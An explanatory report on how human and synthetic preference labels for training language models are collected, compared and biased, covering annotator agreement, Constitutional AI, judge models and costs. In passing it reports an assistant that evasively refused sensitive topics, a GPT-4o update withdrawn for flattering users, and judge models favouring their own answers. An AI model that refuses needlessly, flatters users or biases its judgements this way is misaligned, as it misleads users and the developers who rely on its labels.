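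The two stereotype tests, on which InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, use pairs of nearly identical sentences, such as one in which a mechanic says that "he" has completed a repair and one in which the mechanic is "she". If the model gives the first sentence a share p of the pair's total probability, its score is the entropy

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 when the model favours neither sentence and 0 when it is certain of one. When the researchers instructed InstructGPT to be respectful, its entropy fell, which counts as more bias. But entropy measures only certainty. A model that always made the mechanic a woman would score as badly as one that always made the mechanic a man, and the researchers thought InstructGPT had simply become surer of its choices, stereotyped or not.

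The training data may explain why truthfulness improved and bias did not. GPT-3 often invented facts, so many comparisons would have included one answer with invented facts and one without. Labellers marked answers as denigrating a protected class so rarely that the researchers could not find a significant difference between models. Preference training can't reward fairness if the two answers in a pair are almost always equally fair.

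### HelpSteer3, a current open dataset

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released with the annotators' guidelines. The prompts came from real chatbot users and the answers from 17 models. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part, though 57 per cent of those who judged general prompts were in the United States, 17 per cent in Britain and 11 per cent in Canada. Annotators who judged science, code or foreign-language answers needed a relevant degree, work experience or fluency.

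Three to five people judged each pair of answers. They scored both answers from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, then chose the better one, said how much better it was, and explained why in a sentence or two. An average pair, including the preceding conversation, is about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words. Reading it takes about four minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting any fact-checking.

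The annotators could check facts with a search engine but could not use AI tools. The guidelines told them to rank answers by overall helpfulness first and correctness second. Within correctness, following instructions came before factual accuracy. The guidelines also advised annotators to prefer an answer that points out a false premise, which would favour answer B in the bull example. Annotators were to weigh errors by importance rather than number. For example, if the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, an answer that correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that gets the date and city right but names England.

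About 49 per cent of the written explanations contained a word associated with correctness, rising to 62 per cent for science questions. The list of words included "complete" and "missing" as well as "false" and "accurate", so these figures don't measure attention to truth alone.

Wang and colleagues excluded material from HelpSteer3 that matters for truthfulness and fairness. Annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and requests involving bias or stereotyping. The researchers had already filtered out answers containing stereotypes. These exclusions protected the annotators and made the data safer to release, but they left few examples for teaching a preference model to prefer an unstereotyped answer to a stereotyped one, or a correct dose to a wrong one, if it is trained on HelpSteer3 alone.

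Even so, HelpSteer3 is unusually open. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the collection methods. Contracts with data companies often prohibit publication by default. Outsiders also don't know what mixture of human and synthetic labels the latest models use. InstructGPT's rater instructions are therefore still a standard example, though nobody outside the companies can say how closely current practice resembles them.

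### Why users reward different things

Users know what they wanted from an answer, but Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had to infer this from the prompt alone, without seeing where the customer would use the answer.

People comparing answers to their own questions can tell which personal details are unwelcome, which an annotator who had never met them could not easily do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model wrote one answer with access to personal details about them and one without. Under ordinary instructions, people preferred the personalised answer in 39 per cent of comparisons and the other in 42 per cent. When the researchers told the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35 and 49 per cent.

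However, users are not told to put truth first, and they don't have to check anything or justify a vote. They also choose when to vote, as Meta's users did when they gave hearts to goodbyes. A user who has just written that red angers bulls may take answer B as a rebuff. A paid annotator who reads the same exchange has less at stake and may have a search engine, though annotators too can miss errors in assertive text. Users therefore probably reward agreement and warmth more, while annotators probably reward whatever their guidelines emphasise. OpenAI later linked thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

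There is little direct evidence for this difference. The gap between Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators is consistent with it, but the two groups judged different prompts and answers. A direct test would have both groups label the same pairs of answers.

The groups also overlap when annotators write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. Separating the two jobs makes long conversations hard to collect, because someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

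### How often raters agree

OpenAI's training labellers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. Suppose raters choose independently and a share p of them favours the more popular answer in every pair. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 73 per cent agreement corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16. If raters split 60–40 on every pair, as in the bull example, they would agree only 52 per cent of the time.

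*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a lower figure, about 63 per cent, but this is how often Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons, not how often crowdworkers agreed with each other. The researchers called the agreement poor, though they suspected that the sample was harder than their data as a whole. They had let workers define helpfulness and harmfulness themselves, so some of the disagreement may have been about what the terms meant rather than which response was better.

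Annotators seem to agree more when asked narrower questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.7 per cent of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.0 per cent on helpfulness and 66.5 per cent on safety, so they still disagreed about a third of the time.

Wang and colleagues report much higher agreement for HelpSteer3, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But they calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and deleting pairs on which even those three differed widely. This is reasonable if the discarded judgements were careless, but if they came from people with different values, the procedure removed the disagreement that a fair model would need to represent.

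People also sometimes change their preferences when they judge the same answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 of their comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 51 times (68 per cent). The rate was 74 per cent where they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. The test was small, and given sampling error alone, the true overall rate could be anywhere between about 57 and 79 per cent. The comparisons concerned the use of personal details, so the rate may differ for questions of fact or value.

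### Does every label record a preference?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that many labels, especially on value-laden questions, reflect no settled preference. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Some respondents had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Psychologists later showed that people also form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. If raters do the same, methods meant to combine their views fairly would be combining views they don't hold.

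Their first evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers out of 100. The researchers found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points. That overstates the problem, because the answers were also identical in only 65 of the 136, and a person can reasonably give different answers different scores. The researchers then narrowed the set to 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were all the same. One person had scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classified the 44 cases by their likely cause:

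| Type of prompt | No preference | Built on the spot | Rating error | Real but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Writing and other tasks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives little support to the claim about values. Only four cases were value-laden, and the researchers classified none of them as showing no preference. Greetings were almost certain to be classified that way, because one test was whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. The sample also contains only inconsistent ratings, so it can't show how common they are. And a score can change from 50 to 100 without changing which of two answers the person would choose.

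The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant because 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers picked three pairs of prompts they considered equivalent in meaning. In 71 per cent of cases a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 17 per cent they were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it.

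A single researcher judged which prompts were equivalent, and at least one of these judgements is debatable. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and its supposed equivalent asks for detailed steps. However, when judging a pair about self-injury, the researcher treated a stated protective purpose as a real difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the more consistent half of the raters scored harm 13 points higher on average, and that removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. They count raters as consistent if their ratings varied little across different prompts on the same topic, so someone who scores every prompt about weapons near 100 qualifies, while someone who separates mild requests from serious ones may not. The measure could therefore favour severe raters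 over stable ones.

In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped annotators' recorded preferences, and the annotators did not notice. This supports the view that people build preferences on the spot, but the annotators may instead have forgotten their choices or stopped paying attention.

The evidence shows that some judgements of harm shift with wording, but not that most labels on values reflect no real view. Random choices and wording effects affect training differently. Suppose half of all raters have no view and choose at random, while 90 per cent of the rest prefer answer B. The overall split becomes 70–30, and the Bradley-Terry gap shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85. B still scores higher, and with enough labels the preference model will learn that. Wording effects are worse because they can push many raters the same way, and collecting more labels won't remove them.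 In the reactor example, the average harm rating fell from 80 to 65 with the rewording.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose an inexpensive check in which each annotator judges 5 to 8 per cent of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. If developers drew the repeated items at random from value-laden comparisons, the results would also show how often annotators give such comparisons the same label both times, which the 44 PRISM cases cannot show.

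## How do models produce preference labels?

The simplest way to produce a synthetic label is to show a judge model a prompt and two answers, ask which is better, and record the reply. Developers still have to tell the judge what "better" means, usually in writing. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used short written principles to train an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm.

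### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's earlier assistant often refused to discuss sensitive subjects at all, because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that would decline such requests but explain why. They also wanted people to be able to read the goals of training, which is impossible when the goals are spread over tens of thousands of labels, so they wrote the goals as a set of principles, which they called a constitution.

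The first stage of the method produces better answers for a model to imitate. It starts with a model trained only on human preferences for helpfulness, which often complies with harmful requests. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful about its answer, and it writes that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new answer advises against getting into the wifi.

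The researchers ran four rounds of critique and revision on the answer to each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model had written the rest. Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. Most of the principles concerned harm in general, and a few targeted particular problems such as gender bias. The researchers then trained a pretrained model to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary prompts to keep it useful.

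The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. With larger models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, though an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably show why an answer changed.

The second stage produces the preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate language model acts as the judge, and its prompt contains the conversation, a principle for comparing answers, and the two answers marked (A) and (B). The prompt ends with "The answer is:", and the researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each letter coming next. They then rescale the two probabilities to add up to one, so 0.45 for (A) and 0.15 for (B) become labels of 0.75 and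 0.25.

The researchers used these percentages as soft labels, instead of recording a plain win for A. If $q$ is the soft label for answer A, the usual loss for a preference model becomes

$$-q\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-q)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A),$$

which is lowest when the score gap equals $\ln\big(q/(1-q)\big)$. A label of 75 per cent therefore has a target gap of 1.10, whereas a label of 100 per cent has no finite target and always pushes the scores further apart. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones. Bai and colleagues suspect that this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that its confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

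The researchers also asked the judge to reason step by step before choosing. The reasoning usually ended by naming a winner, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and a policy trained on them learned to give more extreme answers. They found that limiting these labels to between 40 and 60 per cent worked better. A label of 60 per cent has a target gap of 0.405, the same as in the bull example, where 60 of 100 raters chose answer A. The limit preserved which answer the judge preferred but discarded most of the information about how strongly the judge preferred it.

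The preference model learned from 182,831 synthetic comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, all labeled by humans. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts.

Crowdworkers made about 18,400 comparisons between 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, they judged the Constitutional AI models less harmful than models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The Constitutional AI models were also almost never evasive. When asked whether Asians can be trusted, the older assistant would not respond, while the new one rejected the stereotype but also suggested therapy if the user struggled with such issues.

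A change in instructions confounded this comparison of synthetic and human labels. The evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The human harm labels came from earlier workers who had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasion. Part of the synthetic labels' advantage may therefore come from better instructions, not from replacing people with a model.

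Training the assistant too much against the preference model (over-optimisation) made it harsh, or led it to tell users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most of the harmful prompts. Rewriting some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers seemed to help.

The experiment tested harmlessness, and its principles would be a weak standard for truthfulness. Of the 16 comparison principles, two include honesty among other qualities, and none mentions accuracy. Three mention racism and sexism, and five tell the judge to choose the more polite, friendly or cordial answer. In the bull example, a judge asked for the more "friendly, amiable" answer might well choose answer A, which agrees with the user, while a judge asked for the most "helpful, honest, and harmless" one might choose answer B. Since the researchers drew a principle at random for each comparison, the preference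 model would learn a mixture of these preferences.

### Order, votes and reasoning

A model's preference label can depend on details unrelated to the answers' quality, such as which answer comes first. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested SteamSHP, an open preference model that reads both answers together. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, it picked the answer people had preferred 72.0 per cent of the time when that answer came first, but 38.8 per cent of the time when it came second. Overall, it chose the first answer about two times in three.

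Cui and colleagues corrected for position bias by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the scores, which doubles the computation. Randomising the order instead avoids the extra computation. Individual labels may still be wrong, but the errors no longer consistently favour whichever answer the developers listed first.

Developers can also collect several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge is right 70 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of five verdicts is right 84 per cent of the time. But repeated verdicts from one model are not independent, because a judge that has learned the myth about bulls will probably repeat the mistake on every attempt. Bai and colleagues gained only a little accuracy by averaging over five samples of reasoning. Combining different models helps more if they make different mistakes, though models trained on similar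 web pages may share misconceptions.

The evidence on reasoning before the verdict is mixed. It made large models significantly more accurate on 438 comparisons that Bai and colleagues had written to test judgements of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had an open model, Qwen3-235B, grade each answer in a pair from 1 to 5 on several qualities. They either took the digit the judge wrote or calculated a weighted grade,

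$$s=\sum_{k=1}^{5}k\,p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the judge's probability for the digit $k$. A judge that gives 60 per cent to a 5 and 40 per cent to a 4 produces a weighted grade of 4.6. The researchers then measured how often the higher overall grade went to the answer already marked as preferred. The last column below adds half of the ties to the matches, since a coin toss would get about half of them right.

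| Method | Matches | Ties | Matches plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted grade, no reasoning | 76.7% | 0% | 76.7% |
| Single digit, no reasoning | 75.4% | 14.7% | 82.7% |
| Weighted grade after reasoning | 73.5% | 11.3% | 79.2% |
| Single digit after reasoning | 73.4% | 12.1% | 79.4% |

Melikidze and colleagues chose weighted grades without reasoning, which gave the most matches and ran about 15 times as fast as the versions with reasoning. They found that after reasoning, the judge usually put nearly all the probability on one digit, so weighting added little. But they counted every tie as a miss. If ties get half credit, reasoning improves the results for weighted grades and worsens them for single digits, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge less accurate in general.

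Weighted grades also did better on RewardBench 2, a public test of preference models and judges, scoring 74.4 per cent compared with 69.8 per cent for taking the most probable digit.

A language model writes from left to right, so its reasoning can influence a score only if the reasoning comes first. Cui and colleagues describe asking GPT-4 for its critique before the scores. However, Argilla's *ultrafeedback*, open-source labelling code that follows their template, reads the score from the first line of the judge's output and the explanation from the second. An explanation written after the score may help someone check the score, but can't have improved it.

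### Grading honesty on a written scale

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback, a widely used set of synthetic preferences, from 63,967 prompts. Four models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of each grade. It graded all four answers together to make the grades more consistent.

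Melikidze and colleagues publish the honesty scale they adapted from UltraFeedback. The table shortens the scale's main criteria and applies them to the bull question.

| Grade | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confident but entirely wrong | Answer A: red angers bulls |
| 2 | Confident with major errors, or unconfident and entirely wrong | "I guess red probably does anger them" |
| 3 | Declines or says "I don't know", or is confident with minor errors | "I don't know why bulls charge" |
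| 4 | Correct but unconfident | "I'm not sure, but perhaps it's the movement" |
| 5 | Correct and confident, or precise about where it may be mistaken | Answer B: bulls react to the movement |

Answer A might get a 2 if the judge credits its accurate remarks about red as a signal of danger. In either case, the judge must have learned the facts. A judge that had learned only the myth would give answer A a 5 and answer B a 1. Cui and colleagues therefore assessed honesty using question sets with reference answers.

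The scale mixes honesty with truthfulness. A model that has learned only the myth and repeats it is being honest, but gets a 1. A model that has learned the right explanation but claims not to know gets a 3.

The scale also encourages overconfidence if developers use the grade directly as a reward. Suppose that a model's answer has a probability p of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong. The expected grade is 1 + 4p for a confident answer and 2 + 2p for an unconfident one, while "I don't know" always gets 3. All three are equal when p is 50 per cent, but the confident answer has the highest expected grade above that point and "I don't know" has the highest below it. A model that is 60 per cent sure would earn 3.4 on average by sounding certain and 3.2 by expressing doubt, even though expressing doubt would be more honest. The scale does reward precise warnings about possible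 mistakes, so the problem may be smaller for long answers that are mostly right.

In Melikidze and colleagues' version, the preferred answer has the highest average over the four grades. Correctness also counts towards truthfulness and helpfulness, so answer A should lose on three of the four scales even if it follows the user's request perfectly. A judge asked only which answer is better can give more weight to tone.

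Cui and colleagues compared a preference model trained on the separate grades with one trained on a single overall grade. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons from OpenAI, the model trained on separate grades agreed with people 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 62.0 per cent for the other model. On three other sets, the two models were within one percentage point of each other. GPT-4 had graded the four answers together for the separate grades but one at a time for the overall grade, so the difference could be due to either the type of grade or the way the answers were graded.

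What a model learns also depends on which answers developers pair. Melikidze and colleagues generated answers with 30 models and compared ways of selecting two for each prompt. DPO training on randomly chosen pairs raised a model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, from 46.8 to 52.4 per cent. Training on pairs selected by one of their own methods, which favours pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, raised it from the same starting point to 61.1 per cent.

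They also tested an earlier method that uses no judge. It always pairs an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and labels the larger model's answer as preferred. This raised the TruthfulQA score to 59.8 per cent. The larger model presumably makes fewer factual errors, so the labels carry some information about truth even though nobody has checked the answers. But preference models trained on these pairs did much worse on RewardBench 2 than those trained on random pairs, perhaps because the answers always came from the same two models.

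### Using human labels to guide judges

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, combined human and synthetic labelling on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public sources. Language models had written prompts or answers for more than 99 per cent of these pairs. The researchers checked and filtered the labels, leaving 26 million pairs for training. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, equivalent to under 2 per cent of the training set.

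Fewer than 20 annotators took part over roughly nine months. For each pair, they received notes from language models on the type of task, how objective and controversial the question was, what a good answer should contain, and how to choose between the two. Annotators had to check facts with a search engine. They could also consult AI models, but they made the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues call the results gold labels.

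Judge models labelled further pairs, producing what the researchers call silver labels. The prompt for each new pair included up to eight similar pairs with their gold labels. The two answers appeared in random order, and the final label combined several verdicts from each of several models.

The researchers trained a preference model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. They then retrieved eight similar new pairs for each gold pair the model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90 per cent confidence. Eight rounds of this produced about a million labelled pairs.

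A second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. The researchers trained another preference model on gold labels alone. They kept an existing label if it matched the preference of this model and that of either the judges or the best model from the first stage. They also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs. When people checked a sample, they agreed with 86 per cent of the decisions to keep a label and 92 per cent of the decisions to reverse one.

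Human guidance accounted for much of the improvement. In a test on the first round, filtering by judge models alone raised the preference model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, even with voting within and across models. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points. After eight rounds, the score was 79.0 with human guidance and 74.2 without it.

The gain in score also depended on the annotators' tools. It was 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had the notes, and 3.2 points with the full procedure, which included search engines and AI models. The gold labels are therefore human decisions made with considerable help from AI.

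Liu and colleagues found that, on objective questions, judge models working alone matched 75 per cent of the gold labels, people without AI tools matched 81 per cent, and judge models guided by human labels and similar examples matched 93 per cent. People using AI tools had produced the gold labels, so the test favours methods that combine human and AI judgement.

A preference model that does well on benchmarks can still be a poor source of labels. Melikidze and colleagues tried labelling their data with a Skywork model. It scored 83.9 per cent on RewardBench 2, above the 74.4 per cent for their Qwen judge, but in early experiments the policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

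The Skywork method suits questions of fact better than questions of value. Annotators gave priority to objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They would have had to look up the answer for the claim about bulls. An annotator might discard a pair about whether governments should ban bullfighting, or follow a guideline that favours one kind of answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines made labels more consistent but may not fully capture minority preferences.

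### Published principles

Anthropic's current constitution, by Askell and Carlsmith, leaves more to the model's judgement than the short list of 2022 did. When Anthropic released it in January 2026, the company said that Claude uses it to create synthetic training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI publishes a comparable standard for its models, the Model Spec. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company announced that it had reorganised the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

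To reproduce a label, an outsider would need the published standard and would also need to know which passages the judge's prompt contained, which model acted as judge, and how developers converted its verdicts into training targets. Bai and colleagues' limit of 40 to 60 per cent, for example, changed the assistant's behaviour although the principles stayed the same.

People choose the principles even when a model produces every label. Bai and colleagues said they chose theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research. They thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop these principles, and that developers should adapt them to where and how people would use the model.

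## How do human and synthetic labels compare in cost, quality and bias?

The Constitutional AI experiments changed the instructions along with the labeller, so they could not isolate the labeller's effect. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) reports a cleaner comparison, run at Google. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is RLHF with synthetic labels in place of human ones.

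The researchers had a judge model relabel existing sets of human preference pairs. For each task, they trained one preference model on the human labels and another on the judge's labels, then used each to train a copy of the same policy. The judge was a large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, and the policy was a much smaller version. Human raters compared the resulting policies' answers with those of a baseline model trained only by imitation.

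| Task and measure | Synthetic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

On the first two tasks, the differences were not statistically significant, and people showed no clear preference when they compared the two trained policies directly. On the third task, where the baseline scored 64 per cent, synthetic labels did better. The human labels for that task came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had mostly decided for themselves what counted as harmful. The judge followed one set of instructions, which may have made its labels more consistent.

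Lee and colleagues estimated that the synthetic labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Even when the judge was the same size as the policy, people preferred the trained model's summaries to the baseline's 68 per cent of the time. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, but unlike some newer work, it used the same prompts and answers for both methods and had people judge the results. They ranked the results on overall quality, though, so the rankings do not show whether either kind of label made the models more truthful.

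### What a fixed budget buys

Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and synthetic labels, but a developer with a fixed budget can buy far more synthetic ones. Banerjee and colleagues therefore compared the two at equal cost. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Olmo, Llama and Qwen families, on helpful dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the preference pairs with DPO.

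Their estimate of $1.30 per human pair is based on an earlier Anthropic project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for about 40,000 samples. This is probably too low for careful work. In HelpSteer3, the main source of human pairs for helpfulness, three to five people judged each pair. Split among them, $1.30 would pay each person only about $4 to $6.50 an hour for the four minutes of reading, without any fact-checking.

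A synthetic pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. A small Llama-based model wrote the prompts and both answers, and a larger Qwen model chose between the answers. The judge gave 32 verdicts on every pair, which accounted for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness data. With one verdict per pair, the helpfulness data would have cost about a twentieth of a cent per pair.

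| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

Banerjee and colleagues measured quality by win rate, how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answer to the one humans had chosen in an existing set of comparisons. Models trained on synthetic pairs made most of their gains within the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off. One model, Olmo, got worse, with its win rate on helpfulness falling from 87.6 to 79.4 per cent at $1,000 while the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5 to 17.5 per cent. The researchers think the quality of the synthetic data limited the gains, since a single small model had written every example.

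Human pairs brought little improvement at any budget up to $1,000. At $13,000, models trained on HelpSteer3 beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo. On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data, and a small number of human pairs made the Qwen model worse. Its win rate was 41 per cent before training, fell to 20 per cent after 230 human pairs, and returned to 42 per cent only after 6,000. With 12,000 pairs, costing $15,600, it reached 53 per cent, still well below the synthetic result.

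Price doesn't fully explain the results for summaries, because about 5,200 synthetic pairs brought most of the available gain, while 10,000 human pairs left all three models below the best level reached with synthetic data. But the two sources differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. The human summary data dates from 2020, and the synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. The models were first trained to imitate the preferred answers, so better answers would have helped even if the labels had been no better. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the prompts and answers.

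A further limitation is that the scores came from a judge model, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one researcher 72 per cent of the time and with the other 76 per cent, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80 per cent of the time. On summaries, it agreed with them 78 and 66 per cent of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60 per cent of the time. With so few comparisons and so much disagreement between people, the check is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts match what users would prefer.

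The judge's instructions also determined what counted as good. For helpfulness, the judge had to choose the answer that did more to help the user while avoiding harmful or inappropriate language, with no mention of accuracy. A judge could follow these instructions and still choose answer A in the bull example. For summaries, the judge had to check format and conciseness first, and use accuracy only to choose between summaries that passed both checks. This may have favoured models trained on synthetic data, whose summaries averaged 92 tokens, compared with 213 for models trained on human data. However, brevity alone did not guarantee the best score, since models trained on a mixture wrote the shortest summaries and did not score best.

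Banerjee and colleagues show that synthetic data is a cheap way to make small models write answers that another model prefers. They did not measure honesty or fairness, so a developer who wants more truthful answers can't infer from their results that synthetic labels are the better purchase.

### Combining the two sources

Mixing human and synthetic data did not help either. A human helpfulness pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 90 per cent of a budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data still buys about 14 synthetic pairs for every human pair. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested mixtures that spent 95 to 99 per cent of a $13,000 budget on human data. On average, these mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summaries, they scored between 52 and 56 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for human data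 alone and 72 per cent for synthetic data alone.

Both this experiment and the one at Google pooled the two kinds of data for training, but a few human labels may be more useful for correcting a judge than as extra training pairs. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) treats the judge's labels as a biased version of human ones and uses a small set of human labels to correct the bias in a larger synthetic set. This method outperformed simple mixtures. Liu and colleagues also got clear gains from human labels when they used them to guide the judges in Skywork-Reward-V2.

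Human data also varies a lot in quality. Banerjee and colleagues trained models on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. A comment counts as preferred if it scored higher than another on the same post despite appearing later. Models in all three families performed worse than before this training, even after the researchers restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums and removed pairs with close votes. Reddit users upvote jokes and highly visible comments as well as helpful ones, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers. Lee and colleagues had earlier found no meaningful improvement from either human or synthetic labels on this dataset once they corrected for length.

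### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Many synthetic labels come from a judge model choosing between its own answer and another model's. If the judge favours its own, training will reward answers for resembling the judge's writing. This bias, called self-preference, is hard to measure because a strong judge's answers may really be better.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models. In one contest between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen gave its own answers 52.3 per cent of the wins, Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0 per cent, and the panel gave them 54.5 per cent. Measured against the panel, Qwen slightly underrated itself and Llama overrated itself by 4.5 percentage points, although the two models' verdicts alone would suggest that Qwen favoured itself.

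The excess over the panel was much larger in small models. It was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. The panel is made of language models and agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons, so differences of a few points mean little.

Questions with checkable answers don't need a panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such questions and found that stronger models chose their own answers more often. Much of this preference was justified because the answers were correct. Judges were most likely to favour their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at answering, and reasoning at length before the verdict made this less likely.

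A judge may prefer even its own wrong answers for reasons unrelated to who wrote them. A judge that has learned the myth about bulls will probably write answer A and then prefer it, but it would also prefer that answer if another model had written it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by comparing how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's in comparable cases. Only 51 per cent of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant, but they accounted for 89.6 per cent of the total self-preference measured. Poor judging therefore explains many individual cases but only a small part of the overall effect.

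The direction of the bias also varies between judges. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the baseline rate at which it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19 per cent, against a baseline of 42 per cent.

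Yang and colleagues intended the subtraction to remove general preferences for style or length, but it can't do so completely. A judge that favours long answers and also writes them will choose its own answer unusually often, but the baseline won't rise to match, because the designated answer is as likely to be the shorter of the two as the longer. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for a style that the judge also uses. The answers may also have differed in quality, because the researchers treated scores within 0.25 points as equal, while the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average.

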